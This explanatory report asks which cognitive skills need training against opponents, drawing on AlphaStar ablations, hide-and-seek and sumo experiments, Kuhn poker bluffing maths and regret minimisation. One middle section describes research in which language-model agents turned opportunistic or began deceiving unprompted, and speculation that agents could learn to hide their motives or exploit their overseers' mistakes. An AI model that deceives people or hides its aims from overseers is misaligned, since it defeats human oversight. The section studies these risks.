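# Which Cognitive Capabilities Require Training Against Opponents?

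## What does it mean for a skill to need opponents in training?

Some of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems learned by competing. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself. Other systems rarely or never face an opponent. A language model, which produces text, gets most of its training from predicting the next word in documents. Competition may be the only way to learn certain skills, or just one convenient way. This question is most relevant to four capabilities: theory of mind, robust planning, strategic foresight and deception detection. A system needs these when it deals with other agents (people, animals or programs that choose their own actions) or with conditions it has not met before.

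### What counts as an opponent

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-reward actions more likely. A program can learn a video game this way, with the on-screen score as its only reward. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce recorded decisions, as when a driving program copies hours of human steering. Distillation, a similar method, trains one system on the outputs of another, usually stronger, system. In self-play, a system plays a game with current or past copies of itself, as AlphaZero did.

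A training signal is adversarial if another agent's choices affect the learner's reward and that agent does better when the learner does worse. Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This training signal is not adversarial, even when the problems are hard, because no other agent gains from a wrong answer.

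Engineers who build image classifiers use "adversarial training" to mean altering training pictures slightly, in ways chosen to make the classifier fail, and then training on the altered pictures. This resembles a game mathematically, since the engineers minimise the error that the worst permitted alteration can cause. But the alterations come from a calculation over pixels, which has no beliefs to infer and no plan that unfolds over several moves. A classifier can learn to resist them without learning anything about other agents, so this kind of training doesn't meet the definition used here. The definition does cover training a language model alongside a second model that is rewarded for making the first one misbehave.

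*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games along a line according to how far the players' interests conflict. Games of pure common interest, or cooperative games, are at one end. An example is the card game Hanabi, whose players share a single score. Mixed-motive games fill the broad middle. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price. Games of pure conflict are at the other end. Their standard form is the zero-sum game, such as chess, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss.

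Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least two of the players a reason to cooperate. AI research has nonetheless leaned toward pure conflict, partly because two-player zero-sum games are mathematically tractable. Dafoe and colleagues found that 10–15% of the citations to multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Much of what is known about training against opponents therefore comes from an unusual kind of game.

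Self-play is also distinct from opposition, because the copy can be a partner. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses self-play in cooperative games as well as competitive ones. Self-play doesn't always produce sound strategies either. The textbook survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in a zero-sum game where both sides see the whole position, self-play can provably reach a Nash equilibrium. This is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, meaning that each scores as high as possible against the other. With hidden information or partly shared interests, the strategies may cycle instead, and the result can be easy to exploit.

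### The four capabilities and how to test them

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to use it to predict or influence them. In the classic test, the test-taker knows something that a character doesn't. Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, Ben moves them to a shelf, and the test-taker must say where Anna will look. A system can answer such questions well and still fail to use the answers when it has to act, so researchers distinguish literal theory of mind (answering correctly) from functional theory of mind (acting on the answers).

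Robust planning means choosing plans that still succeed when conditions, or an opponent, differ from those in training. To test it, a tester blocks a road or brings in an unfamiliar opponent and measures how far performance falls. Cross-play, which pairs a system with partners or opponents it did not train with, is a fairly mild test. Measuring exploitability is a much harsher one. The tester freezes the system's strategy, searches for the opponent best suited to beat it, and records how much the system loses.

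Strategic foresight is the ability to anticipate, several steps ahead, how other agents will respond to one's actions. A suitable test offers a tempting move that loses to a reply three turns later. The skill overlaps with robust planning, but a delivery robot can plan robustly for ice without strategic foresight, because ice does not react to the robot's route. Opponent modelling is the narrower skill of predicting what a particular player will do and adapting to it, whereas foresight may only require knowing what any competent player would do.

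Deception detection is the ability to recognize from another agent's words or actions that it is trying to create a false belief. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) similarly defines deception as a process that acts on a target's factual premises by introducing false inputs. A test of detection needs cases where the tester knows who lied. It also has to count false alarms, because a system that labels every speaker a liar would otherwise get a perfect score.

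*Among Us* (2025), named after a video game in which hidden impostors lie to their crewmates, gives language models separate Elo ratings for deceiving and for detecting deception. (Elo measures playing strength; a 400-point lead means winning about ten times for each loss.) Ratings based on results may not reflect how well models detect deception, because a team can win without anyone seeing through a lie. Mirakhor (2026) therefore asks the agents what they believe at fixed points during the game's meetings, and derives eight measures of theory of mind from their answers. The benchmark covers more than 8,700 games and 21 families of models.

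### Three claims in one sentence

Saying that a skill needs opponents can mean that training against opponents is enough to produce it (sufficiency), that opponents reduce the amount of training it takes (efficiency), or that it can't be learned without them (necessity). One of these can be true without another. For example, opponents might be necessary for learning lie detection but not sufficient, if the learner also has to understand language. They might also reduce the training needed to learn chess without being necessary for it.

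For a given skill and level of performance, let *A* be the smallest training budget that reaches that level with opponents, and *N* the smallest that reaches it without them. The sufficiency claim is that *A* is finite, the cost claim is that *A* < *N*, and the necessity claim is that *N* is infinite.

If a system trains against opponents at great length and still lacks the skill, that is evidence against sufficiency, but it rarely settles the matter because a defender can reply that the training was too short or the opponents too similar. The claim that opponents make training more efficient fails if, in a matched comparison, a learner without opponents reaches the required level on the same budget or a smaller one. Necessity is the strongest of the three claims and the easiest to refute in principle, because one system that reaches the required level without opponents is enough. But failed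 attempts to train without opponents never prove necessity, since an experiment that stops at a finite budget cannot distinguish an infinite *N* from a large one.

Researchers also have to state the level of skill they mean, because *N* could be finite for playing as well as a good amateur and infinite for playing better than any human. Without a stated level, two researchers could disagree about whether *N* is finite and both claim to be right.

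### Where an adversary can enter

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "opponent-free" training. A chess program can learn only from recorded games between people, by predicting the move the player chose in each position. It plays against nobody during training, but the people in those games were trying to beat each other. If a strong player left an undefended pawn alone because taking it would have lost the queen, the program learns to leave the pawn alone too, and so benefits from the threat that player faced.

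An adversary can enter at four places: the training loop, the process that produced the data, the system's calculations at decision time, and the test. The chess program has no adversary in its training loop, but many were involved in producing its data.

Decision time depends on the design. If the program simply plays the move it rates as most likely, no adversary appears. Many chess programs search instead. For each of its own moves *a*, such a program considers every reply *b*, estimates the value *V*(*a*, *b*) of the position that follows, and assumes that the other side will pick the reply that hurts most. It then plays the move that achieves

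max over *a* of min over *b* of *V*(*a*, *b*).

The "min" is an opponent. A programmer wrote it in, and the program did not have to learn from experience that other players resist.

The program first faces a real opponent when it is tested against rated players. This should not count as training, since a test measures a skill without teaching it. The distinction is less clear if developers build twenty versions and keep the one that wins most often. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes such choices, by developers and users, among the selection pressures that shape AI systems.

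The claim that a skill needs opponents has a narrow and a wide form. In the narrow form, the skill requires an opponent in the training loop, and the chess program trained on human records refutes this if it plays well enough. In the wide form, competition must have influenced the training at some point before the test. The program doesn't refute this, because the human records come from competition. Replacing them with a chess engine's annotations only moves the competition further back. Language models are the hardest case. The text they learn from includes negotiations, courtroom cross-examinations, poker manuals and swindlers' confessions, so hardly any of them is opponent-free in the wide sense.

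### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The direct way to measure what opponents contribute is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what difference it made. Removing the opponent usually removes other things as well, so a fair ablation has to restore them.

Computing power is the simplest factor to match when comparing training with and without opponents. Self-play often uses enormous amounts of it, so comparing it with a program that learned from a fixed set of games using a hundredth as much reveals little about the role of opponents. The amount of data has to match as well, because self-play generates new games for as long as it runs, whereas a program learning from a fixed set eventually sees the same positions again.

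Difficulty is harder to equalise between training with opponents and training alone. An opponent that improves along with the learner provides an automatic curriculum, a series of tasks that get harder as the learner gets better, without a person setting the difficulty. In *Multi-agent safety*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo credits this property for the success of self-play in games such as Go. If an experiment compares self-play with training on randomly ordered puzzles, any difference could therefore come from the opponent or from the order of the tasks. Giving the solitary learner puzzles of rising difficulty separates the two effects. For a developer choosing a training method, the rising difficulty may be the whole reason to use opponents, but an experiment on whether opposition itself matters has to control for it.

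Training against an opponent also changes the reward a learner receives. Two equal players each win about half their games, which gives a learner many successes and failures to compare, whereas a learner working alone on a hard task may fail a thousand times in a row and learn nothing. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play* (2024) comes close to isolating the effect of the reward by training language models through self-play on the same negotiation game, Deal or No Deal, under three different objectives. Few studies make such a clean comparison. Hammond and colleagues say it is still largely unknown whether agents become more prone to conflict when their reward depends on beating others than when it depends on their own absolute score.

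### Withholding opponents as a safety measure

If deception and manipulation develop only in learners that face opponents, a developer could leave those skills out by training a system without opponents. The system would be safer because it never learned how to mislead anyone.

Ngo (2021), in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, sets out a version of this argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems with broad, human-like competence. Humans deceive, manipulate and seek power, and many of these traits plausibly developed through competition with other humans. Systems that learn to answer questions or do other limited tasks might therefore be safer than systems trained among rivals. Ngo presents this as plausible, but does not endorse all eight claims as stated. *Multi-agent safety* adds a reason for starting early. Agents that compete for virtual food might learn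 to form coalitions or hoard resources even if they were never explicitly rewarded for either, and brief later training might teach them to hide such motives without removing them.

Experiments with language models lend the premise some support. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train models in social dilemmas, where selfish choices benefit the individual but leave the group worse off. The models were cooperative at first and became opportunistic. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid against one another for contracts, revised their strategies after reflecting on the results, and began to deceive without being asked to. Both experiments started with models already trained on a great deal of human writing, so they provide evidence about whether competition brings out deception, but much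 less about whether a system without competition would lack the ability to deceive.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this area, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. Training a system without opponents might change its tendencies without changing its abilities. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) gives some reason to expect this, since it reports that the capacity to construct coherent deceptive outputs rises with reasoning ability and skill at following instructions.

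A more radical proposal would keep information about people, as well as rivals, out of training. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urge more work on AI that does not model humans at all. A system that knows human psychology well can more easily find the mistakes its overseers will make, and its work may look good to human judges because it has learned what they approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant concede serious difficulties, since it is hard to tell a system what would be useful without telling it about the people it should help, and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer.

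Dafoe and colleagues doubt that the dangerous skills separate neatly from the valuable ones. To communicate cooperatively where interests partly conflict, an agent must learn to send messages that others take as honest and to tell honest messages from deceptive ones. A manipulator needs the same abilities. Similarly, the ability to make commitments makes both promises and threats credible. They also call competition a "smooth, motivating, and scalable curriculum" and suggest that rivalry between groups may be a valuable way to teach cooperation. If so, a developer who removed the rivals from training would lose some of the cooperation.

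They respond to the danger by hypothesizing that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. Gains in cooperation add up, while gains in coercion tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, as when two chess players both take lessons and end up roughly where they started relative to each other. They leave open how far this holds when the gains are unevenly spread.

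In a related objection, one reader of Ngo's post pointed out that honesty arose from the same competitive history as deception, so a system raised without other agents might lack both. Another replied that honesty evolved because groups found ways to penalize lying, and that a lone system developing among humans would face no such pressure.

Later writers mostly look for a middle course. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends training regimes that do not reward manipulation or deception, and faster progress on social skills that robustly help everyone, such as the use of trusted mediators and reputation systems. *Back-fire Risks*, part of an online course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats essentially every capability for influencing others as dual-use and advises great caution in advancing such capabilities until researchers can trust a system's aims. The foundation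 leaves whether developers can promote the beneficial ones separately as a question for research. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima, 2025) proposes measuring theory of mind as part of safety testing, which a developer can do however the skill arose. The forum post *Cooperative AI* agrees that cooperation and extortion draw on the same capabilities, but doubts that researchers would keep those capabilities out of AI systems by holding back work on cooperation, because other parts of the field are already building them.

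## What could an opponent teach that other training could not?

A developer who keeps opponents out of training, as Ngo's argument suggests, also gives up whatever they would have taught. In theory, opponents could contribute in three ways. A rival that improves along with the learner keeps the task difficult. A rival that is trying to win steers play toward the situations the learner handles worst. A rival that acts on beliefs and plans gives the learner a reason to work those out, because predicting the rival's next move helps the learner score higher. Each contribution might have a substitute, such as a well-ordered set of exercises or a calculation.

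### The case for competition

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sent Elon Musk and others a progress update that described self-play as a key path to AGI. OpenAI (2024) published the email while contesting a lawsuit by Musk. Sutskever called self-play "magical" because, however clever or stupid the agents are, "the environment will provide them with the exact level of challenge". He compared the agents to a group of children, who find each other's company challenging. He concluded that the agents would have to become more and more intelligent, "without bound". A month later he wrote in another email that finding the right algorithm for AGI might take two to four years of experiments in a "competitive multiagent simulation".

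*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "autocurriculum" for an automatic curriculum that interacting learners create for each other. Whenever one player changes strategy, the other player's best response changes too, so old solutions stop working and the learner has to look for new ones. The paper illustrates this with a thought experiment about someone who plays Go alone, placing black stones to surround as much of the board as possible. The best solution is to line the edge with stones, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the game has occupied millions of people for thousands of years.

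Experiments of the time seemed to support this. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) put simulated four-legged and human-shaped bodies into contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The final reward was essentially 1,000 points for winning and minus 1,000 for losing. The wrestlers learned a stable fighting stance, and one learned to step aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. A penalty taker learned to move quickly left and right in front of the ball, which wrong-footed the goalkeeper. Bansal and colleagues had not written a reward for any of these behaviors.

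*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents playing hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders score a point while all of them are out of sight and lose one when a seeker can see any of them. Seekers score the reverse, and touching objects earns nothing. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking the boxes in place. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in using ramps. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there.

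Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at that point. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box, and a quirk of the simulated physics let them ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building anything. That made six stages, each a response to the one before.

### Rising difficulty without a rival

Solitary Go has a ceiling because it is an easy puzzle, not because only one person is playing. A learner working alone through mathematics problems would not run out of hard ones. Leibo and colleagues' more practical complaint is that someone has to build each new task for a solitary learner, which has become a bottleneck they call the "problem problem". If they are right, opponents save the developer work, which supports the claim that they make training more efficient but not the claim that they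 are necessary.

An autocurriculum can also start from cooperation rather than rivalry, as Leibo and colleagues describe. Herders who share a pasture can stop overgrazing by punishing offenders, but punishing is a burden that each herder would rather leave to the others, so solving one problem creates the next.

Competition also cannot start a curriculum by itself. Two human-shaped agents that can't stand up will almost never score a goal by accident, so neither gets any useful feedback. Bansal and colleagues, who call self-play a "perfect curriculum", therefore rewarded the agents for basic skills such as standing and moving forward, and phased this reward out over roughly the first 10–15% of training. They found the early reward crucial, but keeping it throughout training did harm. Wrestlers that continued to receive it learned to stand and move to the centre of the ring, but lost to those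 that had gone on to train with a reward only for winning.

What agents learn from opponents also depends on their environment. *Neural MMO* (2019), which presents a game world for large numbers of competing agents, describes competition as "a curriculum magnifier, not a curriculum in and of itself". Hide-and-seek fits that description, since fewer of the six stages appeared when Baker and colleagues varied the rooms and objects less from game to game. They also acknowledge that the game as built will probably never go beyond six stages.

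Baker and colleagues tested a substitute for the opponent, called count-based exploration, which rewarded agents for reaching situations they had rarely been in before. This worked well when the experimenters counted only the positions of boxes. When they used a fuller description of the room, many more situations counted as new, and the agents moved boxes much less. In hide-and-seek, the experimenters did not have to choose which features mattered.

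The advantage shrank when the agents had to use their skills on other tasks. Baker and colleagues used five new tasks to compare hide-and-seek agents with explorers and with agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks and slightly worse than the explorers at counting hidden boxes. The fifth task was building a shelter around an object, which is close to what hiders do. On that task, the hide-and-seek agents learned a little more slowly than the agents that started from scratch and ended level with them. The shelter-building they had learned over millions of games against seekers was hard to reuse outside hide-and-seek.

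*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of a rival. Small drones trained in simulation earned rewards for passing gates, larger rewards for passing them ahead of an opponent, and a bonus for finishing the lap first. Other drones had the same reward but flew alone. On a simple track with obstacles, the lone drones completed 98% of their three-lap runs. On a harder track with obstacles, they completed none, while the drones that had trained against an opponent could fly it. Across all tracks and rivals in simulation, the drones trained against an opponent won about 91% of their races.

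This is good evidence that competition helps, but the comparison also changes the incentive. A drone alone on the track has no opponent to fall behind, so the extra reward for leading no longer depends on its speed. Pasumarti and colleagues also trained lone drones with a standard reward for getting closer to the next gate. These flew fast on open tracks but failed completely with obstacles, because the reward penalises any detour. Adding an opponent and a bonus for overtaking to this set-up did not fix the problem. The four set-ups did not include a lone drone rewarded for beating its own best lap time, which would have been an informative comparison.

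Sutskever now expects less from competition. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-play had interested him because it creates models from computing power alone, without data, but that in its old form it was "too narrow". He thought it was good for negotiation, conflict, certain social skills and strategizing. These overlap heavily with theory of mind and strategic foresight, so his narrower view still leaves the case for opponents strongest for the capabilities most relevant to this report.

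### The average opponent and the worst one

A system can train to do well on average over a fixed set of opponents, or to do as well as possible against whichever opponent is worst for it. Let the loss *L*(*i*) be how far the system's score against opponent *i* falls short of the best achievable score against that opponent, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *p*(*i*) be the share of games against opponent *i*. The average-case objective is to minimise the sum of *p*(*i*) × *L*(*i*) over all opponents, and the worst-case objective is to minimise the largest *L*(*i*).

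Doing well on average limits how badly the system can do against its worst opponent, *w*. Suppose the average loss is at most *d*, and *w* appears with probability at least *e*. No loss is negative, so the contribution of *w* to the average can't exceed the whole average:

*p*(*w*) × *L*(*w*) ≤ *d*, and therefore *L*(*w*) ≤ *d*/*p*(*w*) ≤ *d*/*e*.

| Average loss *d* | Frequency of worst opponent *e* | Limit on loss against it, *d*/*e* |
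|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 in 5 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 (no limit at all) |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 (no limit at all) |
| 0.000001 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |

If a system's average loss is 0.01, ordinary data is enough when the worst opponent appears in one in five games. If that opponent appears in only one in 10,000, the system could lose to it every time and the average would barely change. The average loss would have to fall by a factor of 10,000 to put a useful limit on the loss against this opponent. A random sample of 10,000 games also has about a 37% chance of not including this opponent at all.

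Rare cases matter little if they stay rare. A self-driving car that handles a certain pattern of ice badly might meet that pattern on about one trip in 10,000. An opponent who discovers the same kind of weakness will recreate the situation that exposes it in every game, raising its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1. The average loss during training is then almost useless for predicting the loss in use.

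A developer who knows which case is rare and dangerous can simply include it more often in training. Raising its share of the training games from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, while keeping the average loss on the new mixture at 0.01, lowers the limit on the loss in that case to 0.1. An opponent is useful when nobody knows which case to add, because it wins by finding that case.

In practice, training opponents often miss an agent's weaknesses. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever reported that OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had beaten a tester ranked among the top 30 in North America, but that people could still exploit it "by playing weirdly". Bansal and colleagues found that after long training, their agents became too specialised in beating particular opponents. They improved their human-shaped wrestlers by training three at once against each other.

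Pasumarti and colleagues found the same problem with real drones. Their competition-trained drone beat a drone trained alone with the standard reward, but drew all three races against a much worse flyer that lost to everyone else. The worse flyer's erratic path put the competition-trained drone in situations it had never met in training, and the competition-trained drone crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start. Self-play supplies opponents of about the right strength, so it can leave out the worst ones.

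Even when training against a rival makes an agent sturdier, the physical contact alone may be the reason. Bansal and colleagues trained an agent to sumo wrestle, then exposed it to gusts of wind with no opponent present. In the weakest wind it stayed up for 372 time steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent that had only learned to walk. But only the wrestler had been shoved during training, and random shoves without an opponent might have worked just as well.

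### Bluffing from the rules alone

The penalty taker may feint because it has some idea of what the goalkeeper expects, or equally because the movement happened to score goals. Bansal and colleagues do not claim that it has such an idea, and they list reasoning about other agents among the skills that future work might add. The racing drone's top speed fell from 9.9 metres per second to 8.7 after its rival crashed, but the drone could have slowed by reacting to the rival's position and speed, without any idea of the rival's plans.

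Poker offers a cleaner test, because bluffing seems to be a skill of reading and misleading minds, and in a small enough game anyone can calculate how often to do it. In Kuhn poker there are three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player may bet one more chip or pass. If the first player bets, the second player either calls, by matching the bet, or folds and gives up the pot. After a call, the higher card wins. (If the first player passes, the second player may bet, and the first then calls or folds.)

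Take the case where the first player bets. A second player holding the 3 always calls, and one holding the 1 always folds. The hard decision falls to the holder of the 2, who beats a bluff made with the 1 and loses to the 3. The pot now contains three chips, and calling costs one. If a share *q* of the bets are bluffs, calling instead of folding gains on average

3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1 chips.

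This is zero when *q* is one quarter, meaning that one bet in four is a bluff. The second player then does equally well by calling or folding with the 2. If the first player bluffs more often, the second should always call, and if less often, always fold. Since the first player is equally likely to hold the 1 or the 3, keeping *q* at one quarter means betting with the 1 a third as often as with the 3.

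The same reasoning fixes how often to call. A first player who holds the 1 and passes will lose one chip, either by comparing cards or by folding to a bet. Suppose this player bluffs instead, and the second player calls with the 2 a share *c* of the time. The second player holds the 3 half the time and the 2 the other half, so the overall chance of a call is (1 + *c*)/2. A call costs the bluffer two chips and a fold wins one, for an average of

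−2 × (1 + *c*)/2 + 1 × (1 − *c*)/2 = −1/2 − 3*c*/2 chips.

Setting this equal to the −1 from passing gives *c* = 1/3, so the holder of the 2 should call one time in three. This agrees with the general rule in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* that a defender facing a possible bluff of one chip into a pot of *K* chips should call with probability *K*/(1 + *K*). Here *K* is 2, so the rule gives two thirds, which is the average of always calling with the 3 and calling a third of the time with the 2.

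This calculation used no facts about a particular opponent and involved no learning. It assumed only that the other player would take advantage of any mistake, which is the "min" in minimax. In *Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn (1950) starts from 27 complete plans for the first player and 64 for the second, then discards those that no sensible player would follow, such as folding the best card. So a system can bluff at exactly the right rate without a theory of mind, and the necessity claim fails for this skill in this game. The calculation does not teach anyone to spot a bluff from the bluffer's manner, because the game contains only cards and bets. Researchers have since used the same game to train language models.

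### Reaching the same strategy through self-play

Self-play can find these rates without anyone solving the equations. The standard method is counterfactual regret minimisation. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains it starting with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player chooses rock and loses a dollar to paper. Paper would have drawn, so the player's regret for not choosing it is 1. Scissors would have won a dollar, so the regret for not choosing it is 2. The player now chooses at random in proportion to these regrets, with probability 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. If the player chooses scissors and loses to rock, the new regrets are 1 for rock and 2 for paper. The total regrets are then 1 for rock, 3 for paper and 2 for scissors, so the player next chooses them with probabilities 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6.

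Poker has many decision points, so the program keeps separate totals for each combination of a player's own card and the bets so far. Kuhn poker has 12 such combinations. For each one, the program calculates how much better or worse each action would have done than the current mixture of actions. It multiplies the difference by the probability that the deal and the other player's choices would lead there, assuming the player always chose the actions that lead there. The word "counterfactual" refers to this assumption.

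If the program starts out never bluffing and always folding the 2 to a bet, a bluff with the 1 would lose half a chip on average instead of a whole one. Regret for not bluffing builds up, so the program begins to bluff. If it ends up betting with the 1 as often as with the 3, half its bets are bluffs, and calling with the 2 gains a full chip on average compared with folding. Regret for folding then builds up, so the program calls more often. The bluffing and calling rates keep changing in response to each other, and their averages over many rounds approach the rates worked out by hand, though the latest strategy may still be swinging widely. Neller and Lanctot say the most common misunderstanding of the method is to expect the final strategy, rather than the average, to reach equilibrium.

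This is training against an opponent by any definition, since each side's regrets depend on what the other side does. It gives the same result as Kuhn's calculation, but with three cards it takes far more work. But the two-player version of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes has more than 10¹⁴ decision points, too many to work through by hand. A faster variant of the method essentially solved that game after 68 days on 4,800 processors. Even the best possible counter-strategy wins less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand against the resulting strategy.

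### When self-play goes in circles

Averaging matters because a learner that only tries to beat its latest opponent can cycle through the same strategies forever. If the current strategy is rock, the best response is paper. The best response to paper is scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Each generation beats the one before it, yet the fourth is the same as the first. Leibo and colleagues describe this as an autocurriculum that "endlessly chases its own tail". The average of the three strategies plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, which is the equilibrium strategy that no opponent can exploit.

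The same problem arises in larger games when a learner forgets how to beat strategies it defeated long ago, as researchers later measured in AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. The usual remedy is to keep training against old opponents too. Bansal and colleagues compared several ways of choosing them for sumo. Human-shaped wrestlers that trained only against the latest version of their opponent won 25% of their matches against wrestlers trained in other ways, while those that faced versions from the more recent half of training won 63%. Four-legged wrestlers did best when their opponents were drawn from the entire history. The past opponents act as a fixed set of examples, so self-play is reliable partly because it includes something like an ordinary dataset.

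Regret methods have a strong mathematical guarantee, but only for a narrow class of games: two-player zero-sum games, including those with hidden cards. If both players choose in proportion to their regrets, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average score against any opponent, including one absent from training. In Kuhn poker, for example, a first player using an equilibrium strategy loses at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

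Outside two-player zero-sum games, regret matching in general leads only to a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal such as a coin toss. Neller and Lanctot give the example of a couple choosing between a film and a football game. Monica gets 2 from the film and Gary gets 1, the football game reverses the numbers, and both get nothing if they go separately. Going together to either event is an equilibrium. Suppose one self-play run settles on the film and another on the football. If Monica comes from the first run and Gary from the second, each plays an equilibrium strategy, but they go separately and get nothing. This can't happen in chess, because equilibrium strategies from separate runs still do well against each other.

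The guarantee also doesn't generally cover games with more than two players, even zero-sum ones. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), MacQueen and Wright look for exceptions among games that can be broken down into a set of two-player games. The guarantee doesn't cover drone racing either, since both drones earn a reward for passing a gate and both lose by colliding.

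An equilibrium strategy is also cautious, which limits how much it can teach about other minds. Neller and Lanctot's practice opponent plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Equilibrium play breaks even against it, while a player who notices the habit and always plays paper wins an average of 10 cents per game. Against an opponent that plays all three equally, every choice earns the same on average. So as self-play in a game like this approaches equilibrium, the reward for modelling the opponent disappears. Modelling helps only against opponents with habits, and a learner could pick up those habits from recordings of their games.

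## How much strategic foresight survives when self-play is removed?

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, on both recorded games and competition, and ran ablations to see what each contributed. Such experiments test strategic foresight only indirectly, because they measure playing strength, which also depends on quick reactions and well-rehearsed openings. Still, playing StarCraft, Go or chess well requires some ability to anticipate an opponent's replies.

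### AlphaStar with parts of its training removed

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy the other side's buildings, while seeing little of what the other side is doing. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained AlphaStar by imitation learning on 971,000 recorded games from players in the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200.

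AlphaStar's main agents then began to play against themselves and against saved copies of agents from earlier in training. The chance of facing a saved copy was proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where *x* is the main agent's chance of beating it. If *p* is 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time. Two other kinds of agent were trained only to find faults. "Main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no agent in the whole population could beat. The exploiters were a practical attempt to supply the worst-case opponents that ordinary self-play leaves out.

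Human games still influenced training at this stage. Training penalized the agents when their choices drifted from those of the imitation-trained version, and often gave them extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues tested what each part of the training contributed, using a rating scale on which a program that never acts scores 0.

| Training, or computer player | Rating |
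|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 149 |
| The game's built-in "very easy" player | 418 |
| The game's built-in "elite" player | 603 |
| Imitation alone | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitator | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the imitator | 1400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1693 |
| The same, with league exploiters as well | 1824 |

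On this scale, a 400-point lead means winning about 84% of games, which is less than on the usual Elo scale. The agent rated 1540 should therefore beat the pure imitator about 93% of the time.

The agent without human data had opponents throughout its training and still finished below the "very easy" computer player. Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of correct steps needed to build aircraft and use them well. Its opponents were copies with the same limits, so it could not learn those steps from them. Similarly, the simulated humans could not score goals because they could not yet stand up.

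Self-play that started from the imitator added only 84 points to imitation alone. Penalizing the agent for drifting away from the imitator added another 380, so combining self-play with human games worked far better than using either alone. The human games gave the agent a good start and also kept it from abandoning useful strategies while it learned to win.

An agent trained by plain self-play, in which it plays only the latest agents, reached a rating of 1519, almost as high as the 1540 reached with a mixture of current and past opponents. But Vinyals and colleagues found that it won only 46% of games against the past version of itself that it found hardest to beat, while agents trained with methods that kept past versions in training won about 70%. Training only against randomly chosen past versions helped the agent keep beating them but lowered its rating to 1143, partly because it played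 many games against opponents it already beat almost every time.

The researchers also tested AlphaStar anonymously on the game's public ranking system. The version trained only by imitation averaged 3,699 points, above 84% of ranked players. The final version scored between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played, and ranked above 99.8% of players. A great deal of skill therefore survives without self-play, by the standard of an ordinary competitive player. But the imitation-only version was trained on winning games by players rated above 6,200, and it scored about 2,500 points lower than they did, so it would almost never beat them.

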